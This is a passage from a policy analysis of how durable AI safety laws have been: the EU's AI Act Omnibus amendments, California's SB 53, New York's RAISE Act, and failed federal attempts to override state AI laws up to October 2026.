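The only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models means that the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal force across the EU and can only publish an opinion on whether the code is adequate. Elsewhere, the amendments strengthened the AI Office. It became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, with the power to inspect company offices and impose daily penalties. The Act now also requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, though the EU's annual budget still determines what it gets.

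The Commission and business groups pushed hardest for the delays. They could point out that the technical standards on how to comply were late and that many countries had not yet set up their enforcement bodies. Digital rights groups opposed the package as deregulation. The Parliament and the Council accepted the delays but undid some of the Commission's other cuts. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of standards, drop companies' duty to train staff, and stop requiring them to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The final law sets fixed dates and keeps both duties in a milder form. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the last serious disagreement was about AI in regulated products, not the most capable models.

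The safety duties may have survived intact for several reasons. They had already applied for almost a year, and most of the affected developers had signed the code and set up procedures to follow it. If Patashnik's argument about investment is right, such companies have less to gain from a delay. The duties also fall on a handful of mostly American firms, while the high-risk rules would have reached thousands of European manufacturers, hospitals and employers. By the spring of 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had also made cyberattacks by AI a current worry. The legislative record does not show which reason mattered most.

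The high-risk rules had none of this protection, because no company had yet complied with them and nobody had benefited from them. A law that takes effect in stages gives its opponents time to attack each part before it has defenders. The AI Act took three years to negotiate, but once the Commission, which had proposed it, changed its mind, the institutions agreed the Omnibus in less than eight months. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

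The Omnibus was a fairly mild test of the Act's durability, though. The 2024 elections had moved the Parliament to the right, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed to amend it. She wanted to keep the law but reduce its cost to business.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Wiener, vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting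 and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September.

New York's RAISE Act also became milder before the governor signed it. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, an assembly member with a degree in computer science, and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with provisions closer to California's. These changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

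| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Developers with models above 10^26 calculations and revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Main duty | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
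| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duties apply from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The two state laws work mainly through disclosure. A company must write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A weak framework is therefore easier to comply with than a demanding one, but the laws make previously voluntary promises enforceable. California also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to send summaries to the state of the risks from models they use internally. The British institute cannot demand such summaries.

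Legislators and outside groups got both laws passed, with little involvement from career officials. In California an organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, a youth-led group that works on AI; the Secure AI Project, which drafts AI safety policy; and Economic Security California Action, which is mainly concerned with economic power. Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act. State officials became important only after the laws passed. California's emergency services office receives the incident reports and its attorney general brings the cases, while New York is creating an office for this work in its Department of Financial Services.

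The AI laws had organised supporters from the start, unlike Section 504, which committee staff wrote before a movement formed to defend it. But those supporters lacked the power to get the first versions past two governors from a broadly sympathetic party. Illinois has since taken up its own measure, SB 315. Each additional state with such rules makes it less useful for a company to defeat them in any one state, but gives the industry another reason to want a single federal law.

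### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, so Congress could undo SB 53 and the RAISE Act without the consent of California or New York. Republicans, who held both chambers and the presidency, first tried to block state AI laws through the budget. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz changed the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband funds. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

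Members of both parties opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general had signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors had asked the Senate to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who moved the amendment to remove it, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy, both important issues in her state. AI safety groups also lobbied against the ban, but they were a small part of the opposition. Most opponents were defending other laws or the right of states to make them, and SB 53 was still a bill when the Senate voted.

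Supporters of a federal override then tried to include it in the annual defence bill, but leaders in Congress left it out in December 2025. On 11 December, Trump responded with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so this one relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. It also asked for a proposed federal law, which the White House sent to Congress in March 2026.

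The December order said that this proposal should not override state laws on child safety. That concession to the people who had defeated the ban was sensible, but dangerous for AI safety rules. If parents' groups and Republican governors can keep the laws they care about most, fewer of them will have a reason to defend a law about catastrophic risk. The draft bill by Trahan and Obernolte offered a different trade, in which a federal testing body would get more funding and many state laws would be overridden.

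As of early October 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws, and they remained in place. The failed attempts to override them are better evidence of durability than the Omnibus, because the president was openly hostile to state regulation and his party had a majority in both chambers. But those attempts targeted state AI laws as a group, so they don't show that SB 53 would have survived if Congress had voted on it alone.

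Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both California and New York when the laws passed and still did a year later, so the state laws have not been tested by a change in party control. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The laws may also have survived partly because a large developer can comply with either at a modest cost. That explanation fits the EU's safety duties less well because they carry far higher fines, but the AI Office has had the power to impose those fines for only four months.
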